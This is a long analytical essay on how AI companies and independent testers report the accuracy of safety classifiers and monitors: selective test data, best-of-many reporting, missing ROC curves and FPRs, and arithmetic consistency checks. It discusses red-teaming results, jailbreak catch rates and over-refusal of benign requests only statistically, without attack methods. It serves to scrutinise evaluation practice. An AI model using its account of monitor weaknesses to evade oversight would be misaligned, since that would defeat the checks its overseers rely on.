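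Google's test set for ShieldGemma leans towards hard items. Zeng and colleagues generated prompts and responses with a language model and used an earlier model, Gemma 1, to estimate how likely each was to break the rules. They kept mostly items with a probability close to one half, plus a tenth of those Gemma 1 was confident about. This choice did not depend on ShieldGemma's results. But ShieldGemma had been trained on items from the same process and GPT-4 had not, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison less favourable to GPT-4.

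Selecting test data after seeing the results is more worrying. A developer could drop benign items that its classifier flagged by calling them "ambiguous". A well-meaning team can introduce a similar bias by rechecking only the classifier's apparent mistakes. Suppose the classifier flags 20 of 1,000 supposedly benign items, and a recheck finds that eight of the 20 are actually harmful. Correcting those labels lowers the FPR from 2% to 1.2%. Each correction may be right, but nobody has checked the 980 unflagged items for harmful ones that the classifier missed. To avoid the bias, the team would have to recheck a random sample of those as well.

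A hospital's test of a commercial model shows how much the choice of data can matter. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, with an FPR of 17%.

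The gap does not prove that Epic picked patients who made its model look good, because hospitals differ in their patients and researchers differ in how they define sepsis. Wong and colleagues also got different AUCs from the same hospital stays by changing what they scored. The AUC was 0.63 when they scored each stay once. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 when they scored each prediction on whether sepsis began within the next 4 to 24 hours. Evaluators of safety classifiers can similarly score each message or each whole conversation. A long harmless conversation gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm, so the FPR per conversation can be much higher than the FPR per message.

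### Running several tests and showing the best

A developer can also run several tests without altering any test set, then publish only the best result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a reader who knows about this selection can learn more from the published result than from one chosen at random.

In the simplest version of their model, each result is the true quality plus random noise. The sender sees $k$ results and shows the reader the highest. The reader knows $k$ and can allow for the average inflation, which leaves only the variation of the highest result around its own average. If that variation is smaller than the variation of a single random result, selection has made the evidence more precise.

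The shape of the noise determines whether running more tests and reporting only the best result helps or harms the reader. With normal noise, extremely high results are rare, so the best of many tends to fall in a narrow range. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, so the best result may be far above the rest and is harder to interpret. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between the two cases: extra tests raise the highest result by a predictable amount and leave its spread unchanged. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the noise is below $x$, more tests help the reader when $-\log F$ is log-concave and harm the reader when it is log-convex.

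The next table is based on a standard deviation of two percentage points for a single result. The "remaining error" is the standard deviation after the reader subtracts the average inflation.

| Tests run | Average inflation, normal noise | Remaining error | Average inflation, exponential noise | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 points | 0 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
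| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.9 points | 8.4 points | 2.6 points |

Examiners use the same idea when they let candidates choose a question. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and pick the one they prefer. An examiner who takes that choice into account may learn more from the chosen subject than from one assigned at random.

Di Tillio and colleagues also show that a reader may prefer selected results to complete ones. If tests are easy for the sender to run but hard for the reader to study, and the noise is normally distributed or has a similarly thin upper tail, the reader can do better by agreeing to see only one result. The sender then has a strong incentive to run many tests, and the reader benefits from them without having to read them all.

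This is a good reason not to treat every selected figure as worthless, but it is hard to apply to published results for safety classifiers because the reader has to know, or correctly guess, how many tests the developer ran. Suppose the noise is normal and the reader thinks that one test and ten tests are equally likely. After the reader subtracts the average inflation, the remaining error is about 2.2 points, which is larger than the error of a single honest result. If the developer ran ten tests, a reader who doesn't suspect selection will believe a figure that is about three points too high.

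The model also assumes that better quality raises every result by the same amount. This assumption fails near the top of the scale because TPR and AUC can't exceed 100%. If a developer can find an easy test on which almost any classifier scores 99%, readers learn very little from the developer's best result. The earlier example, in which a developer could report any one of ten good or bad results, was an extreme case.

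### Choosing among versions of a model

The developer can choose which version to test as well as which test to use. The clearest documented case involves chatbots, not safety classifiers. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions there without publishing the scores of those they didn't release. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

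Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of those private versions, so they ran a small experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points or more, so chance could easily explain the first gap. Even so, a company that submitted both copies and kept the higher score would have moved up the ranking without improving its model.

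Sources disagree about how much a company gains from testing many versions. According to the main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 versions in a simulation raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, rejects the claim of 100 points or more and says the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note apparently also from LMArena, reports a simulation in which the scores of 50 identical submissions differed negligibly. According to the note, the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution, so its result depended entirely on the chosen variance.

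Part of the disagreement is about whether the versions being compared actually differ. If they are identical copies, the whole gain comes from luck and shrinks as votes accumulate. At the margins of error in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, or about five points too high with 16 times as many votes per copy. If the versions do differ, one may truly be more popular with the leaderboard's voters. More votes would not remove that lead, but it may not carry over to other uses.

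The operator also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that companies can't simply report their highest test score. Willison, who writes a blog about software, objected that a company can still look at all its private scores before deciding which version to release. He is right about the incentive. The rule prevents a company from advertising one version's score while releasing another, but it doesn't reveal how many versions the company tried. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors acknowledge that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operator is defending its own product.

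Developers routinely choose among versions, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing. But if a developer picks the best of 27 safety classifiers and publishes its result from the same test, that result will tend to be too high, even if the developer didn't want to mislead anyone. If the test has 100 harmful items and every version has a true TPR of 50%, each measured TPR has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of 27 would then appear to catch about 60% if the versions made independent mistakes. Versions of one classifier usually share many mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. The developer can remove it by choosing the version on one set of data and measuring its TPR on another, as Google did when it picked ShieldGemma's saved versions on validation data.

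## What developers of safety classifiers publish

In their published documents, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report classifier results at a single setting and don't rely on a flattering AUC. Both usually leave out something that a reader would need to place those results on a ROC curve.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's defences against people seeking help with weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on conversations that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's answer as it is generated and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

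According to the abstract, nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming (paid attempts to defeat the system). A universal jailbreak is one strategy that gets detailed answers to most of a set of harmful questions. The abstract also reports that the classifiers held up well in automated tests against jailbreaks kept out of training. The protected model refused over 95% of these jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the unprotected model, according to figures in the introduction. The abstract's one result about false alarms is that the classifiers raised the share of refused requests on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

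These results come from two systems. The red-teamers attacked an early prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. The 95% and 0.38-point figures come from a later version, built on a smaller model and aimed at chemical weapons. The abstract calls one system "early" and the other "enhanced", and a footnote mentions the prototype's high refusal rate. But a hurried reader could easily think that one system had both the prototype's security and the later version's low refusal rate, as with the earlier example of an advertisement that combines two thresholds.

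*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the 2026 successor, which screens all traffic with a probe that needs little compute and uses a larger classifier to check the roughly 5.5% that the probe marks as suspicious. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores messages without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% the year before, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but their table includes a closer comparison.

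| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old system, but higher than that of either intermediate system. Even these comparisons are rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models. Anthropic reports all the refusal rates in the main comparison table, but the introduction uses the more flattering baseline.

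The paper reports no TPR for the final system. Its main measure of security is the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A good reason to prefer this measure is that attackers adapt, so the share of old attacks a classifier catches may not show how long a determined attacker would need to find a new one.

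The final system may well be the most secure of the four, but the vulnerability counts are weak evidence for this because they are so small. If the final system were no more secure than the last generation, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The comparison is also weakened because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns.

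Anthropic handled thresholds more carefully when it compared individual classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers. It set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, which prevented anyone from favouring one classifier by tuning its threshold on the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues used the attacks to tune the weights for combining classifiers. They disclose this, and their appendix shows that equal weights do almost as well for the combination they recommend.

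Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, but they don't report how often. Most people in WildChat are not asking about virology, so a classifier can flag very little of WildChat and still often flag biologists' harmless requests. For a biology company choosing a model, the FPR on scientific requests would matter more than the 0.05%.

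### OpenAI's biology monitors

AI companies usually publish a system card, a report on safety testing, when they release a major model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a pair of monitors for biological misuse. A fast classifier flags messages about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assesses whether the flagged content could help someone make a weapon or do other dangerous work.

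| Monitor | Recall (TPR) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

OpenAI says it set the first threshold by testing the topic classifier on data resembling production traffic and choosing a value that caught at least 95% of the biology content. It apparently measured the 96.0% on the same data, so the figure may be slightly too high. A false alarm at this stage has little effect, because it only sends a harmless message to the second monitor.

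OpenAI made the second test deliberately hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labelled all of them by hand. A developer who wanted flattering results would have left out these hard cases. OpenAI also reported that more than a third of the monitor's flags were wrong, and said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content.

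The card does not give an FPR for either monitor. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful items in the test set, which OpenAI doesn't state with the results. If half of the difficult examples were harmful, the reasoning monitor's FPR was 46%. If a tenth were, it was 5%. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the number of harmful and benign examples.

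A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated these figures. OpenAI explained that it had not retested the monitors because they were unchanged. But the monitors now had to judge text from a different model and, for the first time at this level of biological capability, from customers using OpenAI's API, so their error rates could have changed.

The GPT-5 card gives a second estimate of how much the monitor catches. Red-teamers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 reports of successful attacks on the model. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two were not really harmful. The gap between 84% and nearly 100% shows how much a TPR depends on which harmful items are in the test.

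Critics of OpenAI also report only half of the result. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the launch, cites "84% for the monitor" but omits the monitor's precision. Anyone summarizing a classifier in one sentence is likely to do the same.

By September 2026, OpenAI had switched to measuring the two tiers together, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This is an improvement, because readers can't work out the combined TPR from recalls measured on different test sets. The new test mixes borderline or risky cases from production traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour.

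The Astra card also includes a result from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that comes close to a proper operating point. SecureBio tested the whole protected system, including the model's own refusals, on benign requests and on requests it thought the system should refuse.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | 66.2% | 1% |
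| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards refused more benign requests as well as more harmful ones, so they may not be much better at recognizing harmful requests, which a reader could not tell from the first column alone. If harmful and benign scores had equal spreads, as in the example classifier, the older system's results would lie on a curve with an AUC of about 0.97. Loosening its threshold until it refused 4.7% of benign requests would raise its TPR to about 86%, slightly higher than Astra's. The whole gain could therefore come from refusing more readily. This is only a rough check, because a system made of several models and monitors has no single threshold.

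OpenAI's test of the model without its monitors suggests a real improvement. Safe responses to the most severe biology requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while unnecessary refusals of benign ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. By the same calculation, a looser threshold alone would have raised safe responses to only about 97%. Readers can make both checks because OpenAI published both kinds of error.

### The results side by side

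The next table compares these results with those for Google's ShieldGemma, whose "optimal F1" is reported without a threshold. "Same setting" means the results for harmful and benign items come from the same version and threshold.

| Classifier or system | Published result | Threshold | Same setting? | Benign items | Live-traffic figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, later version (2025) | Single point | Not given with the headline results | Yes | Production traffic | Refusals up 0.38 points |
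| Constitutional Classifiers++, individual classifiers (2026) | Success rate of attacks | Set to flag 0.1% of WildChat | Yes | WildChat | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final system (2026) | Red-teaming results and flag rate | Not given | Yes | Production traffic | 0.05% flagged |
| OpenAI's topic classifier (2025) | F1, recall, precision | Set after scoring, for recall of at least 95% | Yes, but no FPR | Other topics, in data resembling traffic | None |
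| OpenAI's reasoning monitor (2025) | F1, recall, precision | Not given | Yes, but no FPR | Borderline biology | None |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, tested by SecureBio (2026) | Single point | Not given | Yes | SecureBio's benign requests | None |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Precision-recall area, optimal F1 | Not given | No FPR | Synthetic and public data | None |

None of the rows includes a ROC curve or an AUC. Developers usually report only one error rate, or report both on items too unusual to show much about how a product performs. The two figures from live traffic are the most useful evidence about false alarms, but Anthropic could not measure a TPR on that traffic without finding the harmful conversations that its classifiers missed.

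Meta, IBM and Alibaba also make safety classifiers for chatbots, which developers often call guard models. Anyone can download these models, so outsiders can measure their performance without relying on the developers' figures.

### A test of 14 open models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Domyn, tested 14 models on 79,331 items, of which 54.7% were unsafe. It ranked the models by recall. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with 84%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the unsafe items, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges content against a policy that the user supplies, caught 25%. The paper calls such low-recall models dangerously conservative.

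A program that flagged everything would rank first by recall alone. Ranking by F1 would not fix this, because it would score 0.71 on this test set, higher than eight of the 14 models.

Readers therefore need the FPRs, and can work them out by applying the formula above to the published recall, precision and share of unsafe items. They can also get the FPRs from the paper's confusion matrices, which show how many safe and unsafe items each model flagged.

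| Model | TPR | FPR implied by precision | FPR from confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% | 46% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% | 41% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 68.8% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% | Not shown |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 7% | 21% |

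The two methods should agree, but they do for only one of the 14 models, Qwen Guard. For the other 13, the matrices contain more false alarms than the precision figures imply. The accuracy figures match the precision figures, so the matrices are probably wrong, but confirming this would require the raw results.

Qwen Guard has two rows because it can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and "controversial" can be counted either way. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, and note that counting it as safe would have moved the model from first place to tenth. The model and its answers are the same in both rows, so the choice works exactly like moving a threshold. They argue that catching 37% more harmful content is worth the extra false alarms. If these error rates applied to ordinary traffic with a prevalence of 0.01%, counting "controversial" as unsafe would catch 37 more harmful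 conversations in a million and flag about 391,000 more benign ones.

Qwen Guard's two operating points allow a fairer comparison. Going by the precision figures, it catches 47% of unsafe items at an FPR of 7%, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25% at about the same FPR. At that setting, Qwen Guard also has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, so it is better than all three on this test. Granite Guardian's result falls between Qwen Guard's two points. Switching at random between Qwen Guard's two settings would give a TPR of about 64% at Granite Guardian's FPR, compared with Granite Guardian's 69%. A threshold on Qwen Guard's scores might do better than random switching, so nobody can tell whether Qwen Guard or Granite Guardian is better without a curve.

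These FPRs don't reliably predict the FPR of a real product. All of the safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that another automated classifier, Perspective, had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues called an item safe if its score was 0.5 or lower. They report that with a cutoff of 0.3, 90.6% of the whole test set would be unsafe, so about four fifths of the "safe" items scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of these are probably a little rude, and a user's ordinary question about cooking would be much easier to classify.

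Harsh and colleagues justify the 0.5 cutoff partly by stating that F1 peaks there, but in their table it peaks at 0.4 for all five models shown. They report that the ranking of the leading models is stable across cutoffs, so this error probably matters less than the choice to rank by recall.

The low scores for gpt-oss-safeguard may partly reflect a disagreement about what is harmful. It caught 61% of the items about suicide and self-harm but only 9% of those labelled as profanity, which many chatbot policies allow. *PAM (2025)*, which presents a competing filter, reports F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.93 for the same model on other benchmarks, compared with 0.38 here, and its developers had no obvious reason to overstate a competitor's results. When a classifier takes its policy from the user, the wording of that policy can change the results as much as the threshold does, so a score means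 little unless the tester publishes both the policy and the threshold.

### Two more comparisons without curves

In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails, including commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon, on more than 100,000 items. They collected over 150 safety policies from areas such as finance, law and human resources, and had language models write examples that broke specific rules. They then had each unsafe example rewritten into a safe one on the same topic. These safe examples are hard to classify correctly because recognizing the topic isn't enough.

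Performance varied widely between areas. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of unsafe items about cybersecurity but 3% of those based on GDPR, the European privacy law. The smaller Granite Guardian was more consistent, catching between 55% and 90%. A buyer who saw only an average would learn little about any one use. A low score may also mean that the developer never intended the model to enforce those rules.

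F1 is misleading here too, because it can rank random flagging above a cautious classifier that is usually right when it flags something. On rules for human resources at service companies, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model has a recall of 46.4% and an F1 of 48.2, which implies a precision of about 50%. Kang and colleagues designed the test set to be balanced, so flagging 46% of the items at random would give about the same result. Llama Guard 4 has a lower F1, 36.3, although its implied precision is about 78% and its FPR is only about 7%.

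Kang and colleagues give two reasons for not using score-based metrics such as the area under the precision-recall curve. The first is that many commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't return a score. This is a real obstacle, and it also prevents customers of those services from drawing a curve. The second is that, although the probability of the word "unsafe" can serve as a score for open models, they saw no clear evidence that these probabilities estimate risk accurately. This reason is weaker, because the curves depend only on the order of the scores. They could have published curves for the open models and single points for the rest.

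Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which developed several of the models tested. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. For models that need a policy, it wrote one broad policy for each format and kept it unchanged across the datasets. It published the prompts in full, so others can repeat the test and check whether the wording favoured any developer.

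Artificial Analysis's headline figure is the average F1 over the three datasets, which differ greatly in prevalence. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users, are toxic, while 44% of the prompts in XSTest, which was written to provoke false alarms, are unsafe. At an FPR of 1%, the example classifier's F1 would be 0.61 at ToxicChat's prevalence and 0.66 at XSTest's. At an FPR of 10%, the scores would be 0.54 and 0.86. The average therefore favours the threshold with the 10% FPR, although the other threshold does better at ToxicChat's prevalence, which is closer to that of real traffic. Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by also charting recall against specificity (one minus the FPR) for each dataset, so readers can see each model's operating point.

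### Strategy, habit or security?

The independent comparisons are good evidence that habit explains many of the missing ROC curves. Independent researchers could gain little by hiding a weak operating point of somebody else's model, yet they too report mostly F1 and recall at each model's default setting. Harsh and colleagues list ROC-AUC among their metrics but leave it out of their main results tables. Kang and colleagues cite Meta's publications on Llama Guard and Google's on ShieldGemma as precedents for their choice of metrics.

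Security concerns probably explain some of the other omissions. Sharma and colleagues state that they left out some details to keep the system secure. OpenAI describes the safeguards sections of its system cards as public summaries of an internal report that contains information useful to attackers. Anthropic's choices fit this explanation fairly well, since it published ROC curves for its experimental low-compute monitors in 2025 but none for the system it built for production in 2026. Anthropic could also have decided that red teaming was a better test.

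But security is a poor explanation for some of the gaps. Attackers would gain almost nothing from knowing how many of OpenAI's test examples were harmful, or how often Anthropic's probe stopped legitimate scientists. Those figures would mainly help customers and auditors. OpenAI's omission seems most likely to be an oversight. Anthropic's is harder to dismiss as one, because Cunningham and colleagues had evidently measured the rate and knew that it was worse for the probe they recommended.

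The clearest sign of strategy is what the developers emphasize. Anthropic's comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% makes its progress look much greater than the 0.073% in its own table does. But both companies also published results that a purely strategic developer would have left out. OpenAI disclosed its monitor's mediocre precision and the rise in Astra's refusals of benign requests. Anthropic disclosed that experts outside its bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. This looks more like favourable presentation than systematic concealment, although readers can see only the bad results that developers chose to publish.

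None of these studies or documents tested whether developers left results out on purpose. The independent comparisons measured how well the classifiers work, but not whether the omitted results were worse than the published ones. Without that comparison, the pattern could mean that a developer hid some weak results or never thought to report them.

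## Checking published figures without access to the classifier

Readers who can't run a classifier can still check whether its published figures are consistent with each other. This can expose typing errors, figures from different test sets and sometimes a claim that cannot be true. It rarely exposes selective reporting, because a developer that publishes only its most flattering results is still publishing correct figures.

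### What one operating point implies about the AUC

Suppose a developer publishes an AUC and one operating point, with an FPR of $f$ and a TPR of $t$. An ROC curve never falls, so the point limits what the AUC can be. The smallest area belongs to a curve that stays at zero up to $f$, jumps to $t$ and stays there until the right edge of the plot. The largest belongs to a curve that jumps to $t$ at once and to 1 just after $f$, which leaves out only a rectangle of width $f$ and height $1-t$. Therefore

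$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t).$$

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) gives the same limits. In its example, a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 25% is compatible with any AUC from 0.60 to 0.95.

The range is narrower if the curve is concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter from left to right. A concave curve can't dip below the straight lines that join the operating point to the bottom left and top right corners, and the area under those lines is $(1+t-f)/2$. It also can't rise above a straight line that touches it at the operating point. If that line has slope $m$, the part of the plot above it is a triangle with area $(1-t+mf)^2/(2m)$. The triangle is smallest when $m = (1-t)/f$, where its area is $2f(1-t)$. This gives

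$$\frac{1+t-f}{2} \;\le\; \text{AUC} \;\le\; 1 - 2f(1-t).$$

The upper limit holds when $t$ is at least 0.5 and $f$ is at most 0.5. If $t$ is below 0.5 but at least $f$, the best line starts in the bottom left corner and the limit is $1 - f/(2t)$.

A concave ROC curve with a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5% must have an AUC between 0.95 and 0.995. For any rising curve through that point, the limits are 0.9025 and 0.9975. Van den Hout (2003) derives limits for both kinds of curve in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*. Stein also finds that the limits tighten when the curve is "well-behaved", in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*.

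The table applies both sets of limits to the example classifier, whose AUC is 0.95.

| FPR | TPR | AUC range, any rising curve | AUC range, concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.22 to 0.999 | 0.61 to 0.998 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.495 to 0.995 | 0.745 to 0.99 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.71 to 0.988 | 0.85 to 0.975 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.765 to 0.985 | 0.875 to 0.97 |

The check is weakest at the strict thresholds most safety classifiers need. At an FPR of 0.1%, almost any AUC would pass it.

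Some researchers estimate the AUC as the midpoint of the concave range. A formula by Zhang and Mueller, which CBU Statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR* provides as code, gives this midpoint. At an FPR of 1%, it would put the example classifier's AUC at about 0.87 instead of 0.95, so a developer's AUC can differ from this estimate without being wrong.

### False alarms and missed mismatches

If an AUC falls outside the wider range, at least one of the published figures is wrong, provided that the AUC and the operating point come from the same scores and the gap is too large for rounding to explain. For example, a developer's claims of an AUC of 0.99 and a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 5% can't both be right, because no rising curve through that point has an AUC above 0.98.

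An AUC that fails only the concave limits may be correct. The best possible ROC curve is concave, but Feng and colleagues point out that other curves need not be. The classifier with $b = 2$, whose benign scores vary twice as much as its harmful ones, has an AUC of 0.95 and a TPR of about 0.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. The concave limits would put its AUC at no more than about 0.92, so a developer who reported these figures honestly would fail the check. Small test sets can also make a curve non-concave by chance. In scikit-learn's four-item example, the TPR and FPR are both 50% at a threshold of 0.4. The concave limits then allow only an AUC of 0.5, but the correct value is 0.75.

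Comparing figures from different data can also cause false alarms. In the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model, the TPR of 33% and FPR of 17% imply an AUC between 0.58 and 0.74 if the curve is concave. Epic's own AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 fall outside that range, but Epic could answer that it tested different patients.

The check also misses a mismatch that matters. Suppose a developer joins the example classifier's 88% TPR at one threshold to its 1.6% FPR at another. The concave limits for this invented point are about 0.93 and 0.996, so the true AUC of 0.95 raises no alarm. In general, the lower limit exceeds the stated AUC only if

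$$t - f > 2\,\text{AUC} - 1.$$

An AUC of 0.95 would require the TPR and FPR to be more than 90 percentage points apart, but the joined figures are only 86 points apart.

A reader could make the check stronger by assuming that harmful and benign scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, in which case the joined figures imply an AUC of about 0.99. But a real classifier could have all three published figures if its harmful scores were about four times as spread out as its benign ones. A reader who relied on the assumption would therefore catch the mismatch but also accuse some honest developers. A mismatch found this way is a good reason to ask whether both rates come from the same threshold, which a developer can answer in one sentence.

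### Testing the arithmetic

A classifier's TPR, FPR, precision and F1 at one threshold all come from four counts: harmful items flagged, harmful items missed, benign items flagged and benign items passed. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) test published results by checking whether any set of whole-number counts could have produced all the reported scores. According to *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes their free software, the test needs the scores, how far the researchers rounded them, and a description of the experiment.

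Sometimes a single score is enough to show that a published figure is wrong. mlscorecheck's *Introduction* gives an example with 100 positive and 200 negative items and a reported TPR of 0.8545. With 100 positive items, the TPR has to be a whole percentage, so this value is impossible.

More often, the scores are possible separately but not together. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 50 harmful and 150 benign items and reports a TPR of 84.0%, a precision of 80.8% and an FPR of 6.0%. The TPR means the classifier caught 42 harmful items, since 41 would give 82% and 43 would give 86%.

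| False alarms | Precision with 42 hits | FPR with 150 benign items |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 82.4% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 6.7% |
| 11 | 79.2% | 7.3% |

The precision implies ten false alarms and the FPR implies nine, so no table of counts matches both. The developer might have mistyped a figure or measured the two rates at different thresholds. It might also have misstated the size of the test set, since all three scores would be correct with 166 benign items.

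A program can search for a fitting table even when the test set has millions of items. It tries each possible count for the smaller class and works out which counts for the other class would then give the reported scores.

Inconsistent scores can result from an innocent mistake, as a worked example by Fazekas and Kovács shows. The example has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, a printed accuracy of 0.6801 and two other scores. They report that two tables fit these scores, both with 743 correctly flagged items and one with 4,031 correctly passed items. But 743 plus 4,031 is 68.2% of 7,000, not 68.0%, and no table fits the scores as printed. An accuracy of 0.6821 gives exactly the two tables they found, so the printed figure is almost certainly a misprint. The same figure appears in the journal version, Fazekas and Kovács (2024).

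They say their test cannot raise a false alarm, because it uses arithmetic rather than statistics. This is true only in the sense that a failure always means either the scores or the reader's assumptions about the experiment are wrong. Correct scores can fail if, for example, the developer removed 12 duplicates without mentioning it.

Averages are especially easy to misread. Suppose a classifier has 100% precision and 20% recall on one dataset, and the reverse on another. Its average precision and recall are both 60%, which seems to imply an F1 of 0.60, but its F1 is 0.33 on each dataset, so its average F1 is also 0.33. A report that gave all three averages would be correct, even though they look inconsistent. Fazekas and Kovács have a separate test for averaged scores, but it covers only accuracy, balanced accuracy, TPR and specificity, so it can't check the average F1 scores that are common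 in comparisons of safety classifiers.

The test has exposed problems in medicine. Many researchers have trained programs to find blood vessels in the same 20 photographs of the retina. Each photograph is a bright disc in a black frame, and the frame makes up about 30% of the pixels. Counting the frame inflates the results by adding easy negatives, like the recipes and holiday plans in the earlier example. Fazekas and Kovács checked 100 papers and found that about 30% of the scores were consistent with neither counting the frame nor leaving it out. Each of the other scores was consistent with only one of these methods, which showed whether the researchers had included the frame.

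In another case, a paper on predicting premature births reported a TPR of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33% on data with only 38 premature births. The researchers had split the data into five parts for testing, but none of the 918 possible splits could have produced these scores. The scores would be possible if the test data included artificial cases that the researchers had generated from the real ones, for a total of 244 positive cases. Another team had already suspected this error after reimplementing the methods in 11 papers.

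Fazekas and Kovács also looked at ten highly cited papers on skin lesions, of which seven gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies and three had a few that could be typing errors. The scores in the other two did not fit the experiments as described, though an unusual way of weighting the scores explained the problem in one of them. One of these two papers reported an accuracy higher than both its TPR and its specificity, which can't happen in a single test because accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates.

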